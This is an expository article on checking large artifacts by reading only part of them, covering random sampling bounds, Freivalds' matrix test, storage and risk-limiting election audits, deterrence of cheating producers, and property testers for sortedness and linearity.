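# Checking an Artifact Without Reading All of It: Sampling, Property Testing and Probabilistically Checkable Proofs

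## What does it mean to check something without reading all of it?

Checking something means deciding whether it has a property it should have, for example whether a proof is valid, a ledger balances, or an output is correct for a given program and input. The obvious method is to go through the whole thing, but since about 1990 theoretical computer scientists have worked out when a checker can do less. In property testing, they ask which properties of an object can be checked from a small random sample of its parts. Probabilistically checkable proofs are written in a redundant format, so that a reader who looks at a few random places will very probably notice if the statement being proved is false. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power questions a more powerful party that may be lying. Engineers have used these ideas to build systems that verify work done on rented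 computers, and some AI safety researchers have adopted them as a way to oversee AI systems.

The *artifact* is the thing to check, treated as a string of n symbols or of larger units such as lines or records. The *producer* made it and may be careless or dishonest. The *verifier* checks it with limited time or reading capacity. Sometimes there is also a *prover*, an untrusted party, often the producer, who supplies a proof or answers questions to convince the verifier.

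Proofs too long for one person to check were part of the original motive for this kind of checking. One example is the classification of the finite simple groups, at an estimated 15,000 pages. In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991), Babai, Fortnow and colleagues also wanted one small, reliable computer to supervise many supercomputers with unreliable software and untested hardware.

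### Three costs

The effort of checking has at least three measures: positions read, computing time and human attention. A method that reduces one may not reduce the others.

A check can save human attention even when a computer reads the whole artifact. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts its length as a paper at about 60,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean's own checker replayed all 175,187 modules, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, so nothing was saved on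 positions read. Computing time was modest, since a separately written checker got through the full proof in about 28 minutes. The large saving was in human attention, because experts did not have to read the proof. They only had to vet the short statement of the theorem and satisfy themselves that the library proved that statement and no other.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, treat attention as the resource that is running out. They were responding to OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 machine-written mathematical manuscripts, and much of their complaint is about understanding rather than correctness. They are right that the two differ, since a justified verdict of "correct" explains nothing, however little effort it takes to reach. But the Riemann case also depended on a proof so formal that a machine could read it. Only a person can judge each passage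 of a legal brief or a research report, so every position read takes attention, and the aim is to read fewer positions.

### Queries and guarantees

Theorists use the *query model* to count positions. The verifier names a position in the artifact and learns the symbol there. Each look is a *query*, and q is the number of queries. The verifier may choose positions at random and may let later choices depend on earlier answers. A check is *sublinear* if q grows more slowly than n, for example as log n, or stays constant however long the artifact is.

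A verifier that skips positions will sometimes be wrong, so its guarantee has two parts. *Completeness* means that it accepts a correct artifact (with an honest prover, if there is one), either always or with high probability. The *soundness error* is the highest probability that it accepts something it should reject. Rubinfeld and Shapira stress in *Sublinear Time Algorithms* that these probabilities come only from the verifier's own coin tosses, not from assumptions about which artifacts are likely. The guarantee therefore covers the worst possible artifact, including one built by somebody who knows exactly how the verifier works. The error is customarily limited to 1/3, but this figure is arbitrary because repeating the check and taking the majority verdict reduces the error exponentially fast.

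### Why a single error forces full reading

If a verifier checks whether a list of numbers is in increasing order but skips one entry, it cannot tell the sorted list from a copy in which only that entry is wrong, as Rubinfeld and Shapira point out. The same reasoning applies to any valid artifact that is fragile, meaning that at every position, changing that one symbol can make the artifact invalid. A proof in which every line is needed is fragile, and so is an exact copy of a contract.

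Suppose a verifier that uses no randomness runs on x. It must accept after reading q positions, where q is less than n. Spoiling the symbol at a position i that it did not read gives an invalid artifact x′. When the verifier runs on x′, its first query is the same as before and gets the same answer. Each later query depends only on the answers so far, so those queries and their answers are the same too. The verifier therefore never reads position i, and it accepts x′ every time.

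Random reading does better, though not by much. For a verifier run on x, the probabilities of reading each of the n positions sum to the expected number of positions read, which is at most q. At least one position is therefore read with probability at most q/n. If x′ differs from x only at that position, the verifier behaves the same on both unless it reads that position, so a verifier that always accepts valid artifacts catches the error with probability at most q/n. Reading q different positions chosen uniformly at random catches the error with probability q/n wherever it is, so q/n is the best possible guarantee.

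With a million symbols and a thousand queries, the chance of catching a single error is one in a thousand. To catch it two times in three, the verifier must read two thirds of the artifact. Letting the verifier wrongly reject valid artifacts up to a third of the time helps only a little, because the chance of rejecting x′ is then at most 1/3 + q/n, and raising that to 2/3 still takes n/3 queries. A faster computer does not help, because these limits hold however much computation the verifier does between queries.

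The obstacle is weaker for properties that depend on few positions, though most properties people want to check are not of this kind. If x is fragile at only m places, the bound is q/m. For example, checking whether the first page is signed takes only one look.

### Ways round the obstacle

The argument has three premises: the verifier must reject an artifact with one wrong symbol, a single symbol can determine whether the artifact is valid, and the verifier can consult only the artifact. Dropping any of these premises makes sublinear checking possible for some tasks, but with a tradeoff.

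A *property tester* tolerates small errors, which are measured by *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. An artifact is *ε-far* from a property if at least a fraction ε of its positions would have to change for it to have the property. With high probability, the tester accepts artifacts that have the property and rejects those that are ε-far from it. It may accept or reject anything in between. For example, a number of queries proportional to log n is enough to test whether a list of n numbers is sorted. If the list has a million numbers and ε is 1 per cent, the tester has to reject it only if at least 10,000 entries would have to change to make it sorted. A list with one misplaced entry may therefore pass. Missing an error this small matters little in a survey dataset, which is still useful with a few bad records, but a proof with one false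 line may prove nothing. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, raise the same difficulty about auditing a sample of a cloud computing provider's answers, which works if wrong answers, when there are any, are fairly frequent.

The producer can change the artifact's format by writing it in an *error-correcting code*, a redundant format in which any two valid strings differ in many positions. Anyone who wants to substitute different content must then alter a large part of the string, so a few random checks are likely to find a difference. The verifier may still miss a stray wrong symbol, but this does little harm, because only one valid string is nearby and the verifier can recover it. Babai and colleagues needed to encode even the statement of the theorem. Otherwise, a prover could submit a correct proof of a slightly different theorem, and a checker reading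 a few places would not notice. The producer must write a longer string, and someone must also make sure the original content was right, because encoding a mistake still produces a valid string.

**Taking help from a prover.** In the setting that Walfish and Blumberg describe, a customer (the verifier) sends a program and an input to somebody else's machine (the prover), which returns an output and evidence that the output is correct. The verifier does not assume that the prover follows the rules. The simplest evidence would be a transcript of every step, but checking it would require reading all of it, which is as much work as running the program. The prover therefore rewrites the transcript in a redundant format and answers questions about it. This extra work by the prover is largely what saves the verifier time. Many of the strongest methods combine a prover with a change of format in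 this way.

### Fix the artifact, then draw the positions

A producer who knows in advance where the verifier will look needs to get only those places right. An auditor who always opens every hundredth file will pass an archive even if the other 99 per cent are blank. Walfish and Blumberg say the verifier needs "the element of surprise". Similarly, a prover answering questions about an encoded transcript can prepare its answers if it knows the questions in advance.

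An unpredictable question is not enough if the producer can still change the artifact after hearing it. Suppose a verifier asks a firm for line 4,017 of its ledger and the running totals just before and after that line. A firm with no ledger at all can make up three numbers that agree with each other. It can do the same for the next question, and every reply will look consistent even though no single ledger contains them all. The detection probability q/n holds only if the whole string is already fixed when the verifier draws its positions.

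Babai and colleagues considered replacing a very long written proof with a program that would compute any requested entry, but such a program could adapt its answers to earlier questions. They proposed running a replica of the program separately, asking it a randomly chosen earlier question, and rejecting if the two answers differ. A more common remedy is a *commitment*, a short string that the prover sends before any questions and that ties the prover to one long message. The prover can also hand over a complete copy of the message if the verifier has room to store it.

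### Checks that read everything but compute less

Some well-known fast checks save computing time but still read the whole input. The standard example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 test for matrix products. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry of the product AB is found by multiplying a row of A by a column of B, term by term, and adding the results. For n × n matrices, this method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ in all.

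Given A, B and a claimed product C, the verifier avoids this work. It draws a column r of n random bits, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares that with Cr. This requires multiplying a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the producer claims a C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), so that one entry is wrong. There are four possible choices of r:

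| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

The wrong product passes half the time, and no wrong product can pass more often. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) repeats the short proof. Let D = AB − C, and pick a non-zero entry of D, say in row j and column k. Fix every bit of r except bit k. Switching that bit from 0 to 1 changes entry j of Dr by the non-zero number picked, so entry j can be zero for at most one of the two settings. At least half of all choices of r therefore expose the error. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes 20 independent rounds with probability below one in a million.

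Here too the producer must not know r. If a row of D is (1, −1), the two errors cancel when r is (1, 1), and a producer who expected that r could plant this pair. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the test to a matrix written by a language model, provided that all three matrices are fixed before the review begins and the verifier draws a fresh r in each round. The chance of missing an error in each round is then at most 1/2, whatever answers the model gave earlier.

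The single-error argument still applies to this test. In the worked example, the bad entry is in the second column of C, and the verifier catches it exactly when the second bit of r is 1, because only then does the calculation use that column. Each round ignores about half the columns, so it misses a lone error half the time. Drawing the entries of r from a large finite number system instead of from 0 and 1 lowers the chance of missing an error in each round, but then the calculation uses nearly every column and the verifier has to read nearly everything.

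The test saves arithmetic. For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications and one round of the test takes 300 million. The gap is narrower against the best possible multiplication method, and until recently nobody could show that it would last. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how Volker Strassen reduced the number of operations from n³ to about n^2.81 in 1969, and how the exponent had fallen to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected it to reach 2, which would have left Freivalds' test with almost no advantage for very large matrices. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had expected any lower bound above 2 to be nearly as hard to prove as P versus NP, the most famous open problem in the field. The gap therefore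 grows as n^(1/4), which is a factor of 10 at n = 10,000, ignoring constants.

The saving also depends on randomness. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) called removing some or all of that randomness a longstanding challenge, and gave a deterministic method that is faster than multiplication when only a limited number of entries can be wrong. Chen has since shown that, in a model that counts each exact operation on real numbers as one step, a deterministic check that is right for all matrices needs on the order of n^(9/4) steps, the same exponent as multiplying them.

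Freivalds' randomized test saves work only when computing the answer takes much more work than reading the material. *Maverick* (2026), a system for verifying the output of language models that run on someone else's hardware, uses the test and has to work around this limit. Multiplying an n × n matrix by a single column takes about n² operations, and so does the test, so the verifier could just compute the product itself. This kind of check also saves no work on a contract or a laboratory notebook, where most of the work is reading.

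## How much can a random sample tell you?

The simplest way to read less of an artifact is to check only a random sample of its units. A reviewer can sample lines from a software change, and an auditor can sample invoices from a cabinet, without needing a special format or the producer's help. A small sample will probably miss a single error, because checking q of n units finds it with probability only q/n. Sampling is much more likely to find an error when there are many.

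### Sample size

Suppose a fraction ε of the units are faulty, and the verifier recognises a faulty unit on seeing it. One random draw misses the faults with probability 1 − ε, so q independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − ε)^q. The verifier wants this to be at most some small number δ. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), the miss probability is at most e^(−εq), and it is enough to take

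q ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. For 99 per cent, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. If 1 per cent of the units are faulty, the verifier therefore needs about 300 draws for 95 per cent confidence and about 460 for 99 per cent. Raising the sensitivity increases the sample size more than raising the confidence does. Looking for an error rate ten times lower takes ten times as many draws, while going from 95 to 99.9 per cent confidence multiplies the sample by only 2.3.

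The length n does not appear in the formula. Three hundred draws are as likely to find a faulty line among ten thousand lines as among ten billion, as long as the same fraction is faulty.

The formula can also bound the error rate after a verifier has checked q units and found no errors. If the true error rate were above 3/q, a clean sample would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most 3/q. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder addressed to surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" A surgeon who has lost none of 30 patients can be 95 per cent confident only that the death rate is at most about 10 per cent.

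The bound is a worst case and makes a poor estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it to be conservative may lead to worse decisions. Suppose a firm has found no errors in 300 lines from a new supplier, and knows that its old supplier gets 0.5 per cent of lines wrong. The rule of three gives the new supplier a bound of 1 per cent, which seems to favour the old one. But if every error rate was equally plausible beforehand, the new supplier's expected rate after 300 clean lines is 1/302, or about 0.33 per cent. Winkler and colleagues would rather the firm stated what it believed beforehand and used all of it. That is good advice for choosing a supplier, but it gives up the worst-case guarantee, because the answer then depends on assumptions about the artifact as well as on the verifier's coin tosses.

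A verifier who never draws the same unit twice does slightly better than the formula. With k faulty units among n, the first draw misses with probability (n − k)/n. The second misses with probability (n − k − 1)/(n − 1), because one good unit has gone, and so on:

P(miss) = (n − k)/n × (n − k − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − k − q + 1)/(n − q + 1).

Every factor after the first is smaller than 1 − k/n, so the product is below (1 − ε)^q. The difference is negligible when the sample is a small part of the artifact, but it matters when faults are few and the sample has to be large. In that case, the sample misses each fault with probability 1 − q/n and misses all k with probability close to (1 − q/n)^k, so the verifier needs about n(1 − δ^(1/k)) units. For a single fault this is n(1 − δ), which agrees with the q/n limit.

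### A software change of 100,000 lines

A reviewer must accept or reject a 100,000-line change and wants a 95 per cent chance of noticing if something is wrong with it.

| Faulty lines | Error rate | Lines to read for 95 per cent | Chance that 300 lines include a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, scattered | 1 per cent | about 300 | 95 per cent |
| 10, scattered | 0.01 per cent | about 25,900 | 3 per cent |
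| 1 | 0.001 per cent | 95,000 | 0.3 per cent |

The errors in the first row might come from an author's bad habit, such as never checking that a file exists before opening it. A reviewer who reads 300 lines finds about three examples on average. That is enough to justify sending the change back, although the reviewer still does not know where the other 997 or so are.

With ten faulty lines, the reviewer has to read a quarter of the change. Without the correction for repeated draws, the formula would give 30,000 lines for this row and 300,000 for the last, which is three times the number of lines in the change.

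The one faulty line in the last row might let anybody log in with an empty password. A reviewer who reads 300 lines will almost certainly miss it, and can then correctly conclude only that no more than about 1 per cent of the lines are faulty, which could still mean a thousand such lines.

These figures also assume that the reviewer notices every fault in the sample. A reviewer who notices a faulty line only half the time finds faulty lines at a rate of ε/2, and has to read twice as much for the same confidence.

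### Clusters and pairs

If the reviewer draws single lines, the miss probability depends only on how many faulty lines there are, not on whether the 1,000 are scattered or all in one place. But people rarely read code one line at a time, since a line makes little sense without its neighbours. Suppose the change consists of 100 files of 1,000 lines each and the reviewer reads whole files. If each file contains ten faulty lines, reading any one file is enough to expose the problem. If one file contains all of them, reading three files finds it with probability only 3 per cent, because those 3,000 lines amount to just three draws. Reaching 95 per cent confidence then takes 95 files.

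A reviewer who suspects that faults are clustered can spread the sample across the files. If every line of one file is faulty, checking one line from each of the 100 files is certain to find a fault.

A fault is harder to catch when no single line contains it. For example, line 2,000 may set a time limit in seconds, while line 90,000 reads the same number as milliseconds. Each line is correct on its own, so a reviewer who judges lines one by one will pass both, even after reading all 100,000. A reviewer who compares the sampled lines with each other can find the fault only if the sample includes both, which happens with probability about (q/n)², or 9 in a million for a sample of 300 lines.

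Even many such pairs are hard to find by random sampling. If a text has 1,000 separate contradictory pairs, a sample of q lines contains both lines of about 1,000 × (q/n)² of them on average. Raising that average to 3, for 95 per cent confidence, takes about 5,500 lines. If each of the 2,000 lines involved were visibly wrong on its own, 150 would be enough. For a fixed density of contradictions, the required sample also grows with the length of the text, in proportion to √n. To do better, the verifier has to choose positions worth comparing, as testers of global structure do.

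### Auditing stored data

Independent draws work well for checking remote storage. A customer who has sent a large file to a storage company and deleted the local copy may want to know whether the company still has all of it. Downloading the file would answer the question, but it is expensive. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes how the customer can check by sampling instead.

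The customer cuts the file into blocks, uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each, and uploads the tags with the file. The customer then needs to keep only a small, fixed amount of data, including the key. For an audit, the customer names a random set of blocks, and the server must combine those blocks and their tags into one short reply, which stays the same size however many blocks the customer names. Without those blocks, the server has practically no chance of passing the customer's check.

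Checking about 460 random blocks detects the loss of 1 per cent of the file with 99 per cent probability, because 0.99^460 is just under 0.01. The same number is enough for a file of ten million blocks. The customer has to read the whole file once, at the start, to compute the tags, which the server then stores. The server reads 460 blocks per audit.

These audits protect the customer against a company that discards a large part of the data to save space, but they offer little protection against the loss of a single block. In a file of ten million blocks, an audit would detect that loss about once in 22,000 attempts. *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns) therefore combines the audits with an error-correcting code, so that the customer can repair small losses.

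### Auditing elections

Election officials sample ballots to check whether the right candidate won. One misread ballot makes the count wrong, but it can change the winner only if the race is practically tied. *Doing More With Less* (2025) examines a method in which auditors compare machine records with paper ballots and test whether the total number of mismatches exceeds the smallest number that could make the reported outcome wrong.

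This smallest number depends on the margin. When a scanner reads a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner, the reported lead grows by two. If the reported lead is M votes and the winner did not really win, the scanners must have misread at least M/2 ballot cards. Officials divide M by the number of cards to get the *diluted margin* μ, so a wrong outcome means an error rate of at least μ/2. Putting this into the formula gives

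q ≥ 2 ln(1/α) / μ,

where α is the *risk limit*, the largest acceptable chance of letting a wrong outcome stand. It is the soundness error of the audit. At α = 3 per cent the sample is about 7/μ. The estimates that the Colorado Secretary of State publishes before each audit run about 4 per cent higher, because the state's formula allows for an occasional discrepancy. Four of them, from primaries in 2022 and 2024, show how little the number of cards matters:

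| Contest | Ballot cards | Diluted margin | Cards to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson County, Democratic presidential primary | 174,385 | 31.49 per cent | 23 |
| Colorado, Republican primary for governor | 1,073,075 | 3.74 per cent | 195 |
| Cheyenne County, Democratic presidential primary | 659 | 3.03 per cent | 240 |
| Douglas County, Republican primary for sheriff | 85,860 | 0.94 per cent | 771 |

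Cheyenne County had to look at more than a third of its cards. Its reported lead was 20 votes, and at least ten cards would have to be misread to produce that lead falsely. With so few cards, it is worth correcting for repeated draws, because a sample of about 194 different cards would have the same risk of missing all ten.

According to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), the size of the first sample hardly affects the risk, provided the auditors correctly calculate how strong the evidence is and keep adding ballots while it is weak, up to a full hand count if necessary. Drawing a fixed sample is therefore not enough to make an audit risk-limiting. When the paper appeared, its authors knew of no law requiring such an audit. By November 2026, when Texas began its first mandatory one, 16 states already used them, according to Texas officials cited in *Texas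 launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026).

### What an election audit needs

Boulder County's *2026 Primary Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2026) describes an ordinary audit, which followed the primary of 30 June 2026. The county had 100,423 ballot cards. The closest contest it audited at county level was the Republican nomination for a seat in Congress, with a lead of 2,721 votes and a diluted margin of 2.71 per cent. At a risk limit of 3 per cent, the county examined 289 cards, including its share of a statewide audit, and found no discrepancies. The county's *2025 Coordinated Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2025) reports that in November 2025, when margins were wider, the audit needed only 93 of 121,584 cards.

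The small sample depends on a lot of record-keeping, set out in the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024). The county keeps the paper ballots in sealed containers, in the order they were scanned, and logs everyone who handles the containers. It maintains a *ballot manifest*, a list of every batch with its size and container, which must be produced independently of the voting system. It also exports the *cast vote records*, the machine's reading of each ballot card. In Boulder, the scanner prints a number on each card so that staff can match any record to its card.

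The county then checks that the number of records matches the number of cards in the manifest, and that the votes in the records add up to the reported totals. Without the second check, a county could submit accurate records alongside a false result, and no sample of cards would reveal it. A computer therefore reads every record before people look at a few hundred cards.

On the tenth day after the election, the county uploads the manifest and the records, each with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Three days later, members of the public roll a ten-sided die 20 times, and software uses the resulting number to choose the cards. Nobody can know the sample while the records can still be changed. Board members from different parties then fetch each card, or watch staff fetch it, and enter what they see on it. Software compares their entries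 with the machine's.

If the voting system cannot export cast vote records, auditors have to run a *polling audit*, estimating each candidate's share from a random sample of q ballots. The random error shrinks only as 1/√q and has to be smaller than the margin μ, so the sample grows as 1/μ². Halving the margin doubles the sample in a comparison audit and quadruples it in a polling audit. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) identifies margins below 1 per cent as the problem for polling audits. Such margins are rare but push many officials towards comparison audits.

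Preparing the manifest can take more work than checking the sample. Someone ordinarily has to account for every ballot in every batch before the drawing begins, so the time needed grows with the number of ballots. The same paper proposes certifying the manifest statistically, with an error that is small relative to the margin. In its model of California with a 3 per cent margin, this cuts the time for a comparison audit by a factor of about 438 and for a polling audit by about 27. Nearly all the effort in the conventional comparison audit evidently goes into preparation.

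Georgia's auditors have to count more ballots because they sample in clusters, drawing whole batches. In November 2026 they counted 600 batches, containing 1,050,204 ballots, to confirm 20 contests at a 5 per cent risk limit, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report Georgia Presidential Contest, November 2020* (2020) explains that the 0.3 per cent margin in the 2020 presidential race required a full hand count of just over five million ballots. By the formula above, about 2,000 single cards would have been enough for a comparison audit at a 5 per cent risk limit, if the state could have matched each card to a machine record.

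An audit covers only the contests and records it samples. Robinson (2026) reports in *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* that the Republican Party in Boulder County defended its refusal to certify the midterm results in December 2026. The party said that the audit had covered only races won by wide margins, and that the county's canvass board could not verify signatures, chain of custody or software. One of the objectors said he was not claiming evidence of wrongdoing, and the state had already made the results official. The point about scope is correct. A sample large enough for a landslide gives much weaker evidence about a close race on the same ballots, and comparing paper with machine records cannot show whether the right people cast the paper ballots. But officials check signatures and custody by other means, and a gap in what one audit covers is not evidence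 that the result is wrong.

### Deterring a producer who weighs the odds

So far the faults have been fixed in advance. But a producer who decides whether to cheat may respond to the chance of an inspection, and a verifier can use this to read much less.

Take a contractor who must run 1,000 safety tests and is tempted to invent some of the results. Let g be the gain from faking one test, L the penalty for each fake that the verifier discovers, and p the probability that the verifier checks any given test. Assume that a check always exposes a fake and that the contractor then loses the gain as well. Faking one test is worth, on average,

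(1 − p)g − pL.

It does not pay if this is zero or less, which means that pL + pg ≥ g, or

p ≥ g / (g + L).

If faking a test saves a contractor $100 and the penalty for being caught is $9,900, checking 1 per cent of the tests is enough to deter faking. The verifier repeats ten of the 1,000 tests, chosen at random. If the contractor had faked ten, these checks would find a fake only about 10 per cent of the time, but a contractor who understands the odds has no reason to fake any.

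Deterrence is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the miss probability, which holds whatever the producer wants. It works only if the verifier has not underestimated g, the producer believes the checks will happen, and the faults are deliberate. A penalty may make a careless contractor more careful, but it does nothing about a fault that nobody knows is there. The verifier also has to keep checking even when the checks find nothing, as they will if deterrence works.

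The penalty also has to grow with the number of fakes. If the contract caps the total penalty at $9,900, a contractor who fakes all 1,000 tests is certain to be caught, but still makes $89,100 after paying the fine and losing the gain on the ten tests that the verifier checked.

When the producer has nothing to lose, L is zero and the condition becomes p ≥ 1, so the verifier has to check everything. An anonymous contributor or a company about to go bankrupt is in this position.

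Nor does any penalty help if the producer can predict the sample, because p is then zero for every test outside it.

Deterrence is also a poor defence against a single irreversible harm. The condition compares the producer's gain with the producer's penalty and leaves out the victim's loss. At a checking rate of 1 per cent, a cheat succeeds 99 times in 100, and later punishment does not undo the harm from a dangerous drug or a leaked key. The gain from a single act may also be very large. If a programmer stands to receive $10 million for hiding a back door in one of 100,000 lines, a 1 per cent checking rate deters only with a penalty of $990 million. No programmer could pay that, so the verifier has only a 1 per cent chance of finding the line.

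## Which properties can be tested by reading a small part?

Sampling single units misses faults in how the units relate to one another. Every number in a badly disordered list may look plausible alone, so the verifier has to compare entries, and the number of queries it needs depends on which entries it compares. A few hundred well-chosen queries are enough to test some properties in an artifact of any length, but for other properties no choice of queries is much better than reading everything.

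### What a tester guarantees

In property testing, a property is a set of objects. The property of being sorted, for example, is the set of all sorted lists. A tester must accept any object in the set with probability at least 2/3, and reject any object that is ε-far from everything in the set with probability at least 2/3.

A tester has *one-sided error* if it always accepts a valid object. It can then reject only after reading symbols that no valid object contains together, so those symbols prove that the object is invalid. Some properties cannot be tested this way from a small sample. *Polynomial Property Testing* (Gishboliner and Shapira, 2025) compares the most basic tests to election polling. To tell whether a party has at least half the votes or falls short by a margin of ε, a tester counts a random sample of about 1/ε² votes. No small sample can prove that the party fell short, so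 this tester has *two-sided error*, meaning that it sometimes rejects a valid object.

A *non-adaptive* tester fixes all its queries before it sees any answers, while an *adaptive* one can use earlier answers to choose later queries.

The definition allows a tester to reject an object with a single wrong symbol, even if a buyer would accept data that are 99.9 per cent right. A *tolerant* tester must also accept objects that are close enough to having the property. Tolerant testing can be much harder. Fischer and Fortnow constructed properties that an ordinary tester can check with a constant number of queries, but a tolerant tester cannot.

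Property testing came from software testing. Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld looked for ways to check programs for numerical functions by testing whether their outputs were consistent with each other. Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan turned this into a general definition of property testing in the mid-1990s, and Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Dana Ron soon broadened it and applied it to graphs. Goldreich (1998), in *Combinatorial Property Testing (a survey)*, says that their version was inspired by a theory of learning functions from random examples. Their version allows some positions to count more than others when measuring distance, though most work weights them equally.

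### Disorder at every scale

Comparing random entries with the ones that follow them is not a reliable way to test whether a list is sorted. In the list n/2 + 1, …, n, 1, …, n/2, which is a sorted list with its two halves swapped, only one adjacent pair is out of order. If the list has a million entries, each comparison has about one chance in a million of finding that pair. Yet the list is far from sorted. Every entry in the first half is larger than every entry in the second, so at least half the entries have to change.

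Another test compares two entries chosen at random from the list. It detects the swapped halves quickly but fails on 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, …, where only neighbours are out of order. Half the entries again have to change, but a random comparison has only one chance in a million of finding a fault. Comparing all the entries in a random sample with each other works better, but the sample must still grow in proportion to √n, as it did for contradictory pairs of lines.

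Doing both checks does not solve the problem either. Suppose the producer swaps neighbouring blocks of 1,000 entries throughout the list. The first check then finds a fault once in 2,000 attempts, and the second once in 1,000. Since the disorder can be at any scale, the verifier has to check every scale, from neighbouring entries up to the two halves of the list. If each scale is twice the one before, there are about log₂ n scales, or 20 for a million entries.

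Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999), in *Spot-Checkers*, cover every scale with ordinary binary search. The verifier picks a random position i, reads the value there and searches for that value as if the list were sorted. It looks at the middle entry, moves to the left half if the value is smaller or the right half if it is larger, and continues in the same way. If the search does not end at position i, the verifier rejects. (It treats equal values as if the one further left were smaller.)

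In the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 7, for example, the middle entry is 3. A binary search for 2 goes left to 1, then right to 4, and fails. Searches for 4 and 6 also fail, while those for 1, 3, 5 and 7 succeed.

The four values that the searches find are in increasing order, as are the values found by any set of successful searches. When the searches for the values at two positions i < j both succeed, they follow the same path from the middle entry until they separate at some entry k. The search for the value at i stops at k or goes left, and the search for the value at j stops at k or goes right. The value at i is therefore no larger than the value at k, which is no larger than the value at j.

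Changing only the entries whose searches fail is therefore enough to sort the list. If the list is ε-far from sorted, at least a fraction ε of searches fail, so the verifier can sample searches to find a failure, as it would sample lines to find a faulty one. At ε = 1 per cent, about 300 searches give a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. Each search reads about 20 entries in a list of a million, so the verifier makes about 6,000 queries. For a billion entries it makes about 9,000. The number of queries is proportional to (log n)/ε for a list of n entries. The error is one-sided: the verifier never rejects a sorted list, because no search fails in one.

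The log n cannot be removed. To see why, let n be a power of 2 and start with the sorted list 0, 1, …, n − 1. For each block length 1, 2, 4, and so on up to n/2, make a separate list by swapping neighbouring blocks of that length. This gives log₂ n lists, each half wrong. Swapping blocks of length 2^k flips one binary digit of every value. If positions are numbered from 0 in binary, the order of two entries depends on the first digit in which their positions differ, so any given pair is out of order in exactly one of the lists.

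A tester that reads q positions can expose at most q − 1 of these lists, because if any two of those positions first differ at a given digit, so do two that are neighbors in sorted order. A non-adaptive tester with one-sided error must expose each list with probability at least 2/3, so it needs more than (2/3) log₂ n queries. Ergün and colleagues proved a log n lower bound for all checkers that only compare entries, and Raskhodnikova's *Property Testing Tutorial* cites later proofs that no tester can do better.

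A sorting program can produce an ordered list and still be wrong. A program that always outputs 1, 2, 3, …, n passes every test for order, whatever numbers it received. Ergün and colleagues therefore also draw random entries from the input and look for them in the output by binary search. They measure errors by insertions and deletions rather than Hamming distance, because one missing entry at the start of the output shifts all the others by one place.

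### The linearity test

Suppose a producer supplies a table with a value f(x), either 0 or 1, for every string x of m bits. Adding two strings means adding them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The table is *linear* if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. In a linear table, f(x) is always the sum of a fixed selection of the bits of x, such as the first and the third.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test chooses x and y at random, looks up f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and rejects if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y). Rubinfeld and Shapira report that if the test rejects with probability δ below 2/9, the table of f's values agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction 1 − δ/2 of its entries. The test therefore rejects a table that is ε-far from linear with probability at least the smaller of 2ε and 2/9. At ε = 1 per cent, 150 rounds of three queries each, or 450 queries in total, are enough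 for 95 per cent confidence, even when the table covers all 40-bit strings and has about a trillion entries.

As with lists, the choice of rule matters. In arithmetic modulo 10,000, where only the last four digits count, every linear function increases by f(1) when x increases by 1. A verifier could test whether f(x + 1) − f(x) = f(1) at random places. But if f(x) is the last two digits of x, this equation holds 99 per cent of the time, even though the table disagrees with every linear function on 99 per cent of its entries. Rubinfeld and Sudan call a set of local rules a *robust characterisation* if any object that satisfies most of them is close to one that satisfies them all. The rule about random sums is robust in this sense, unlike the rule about single steps.

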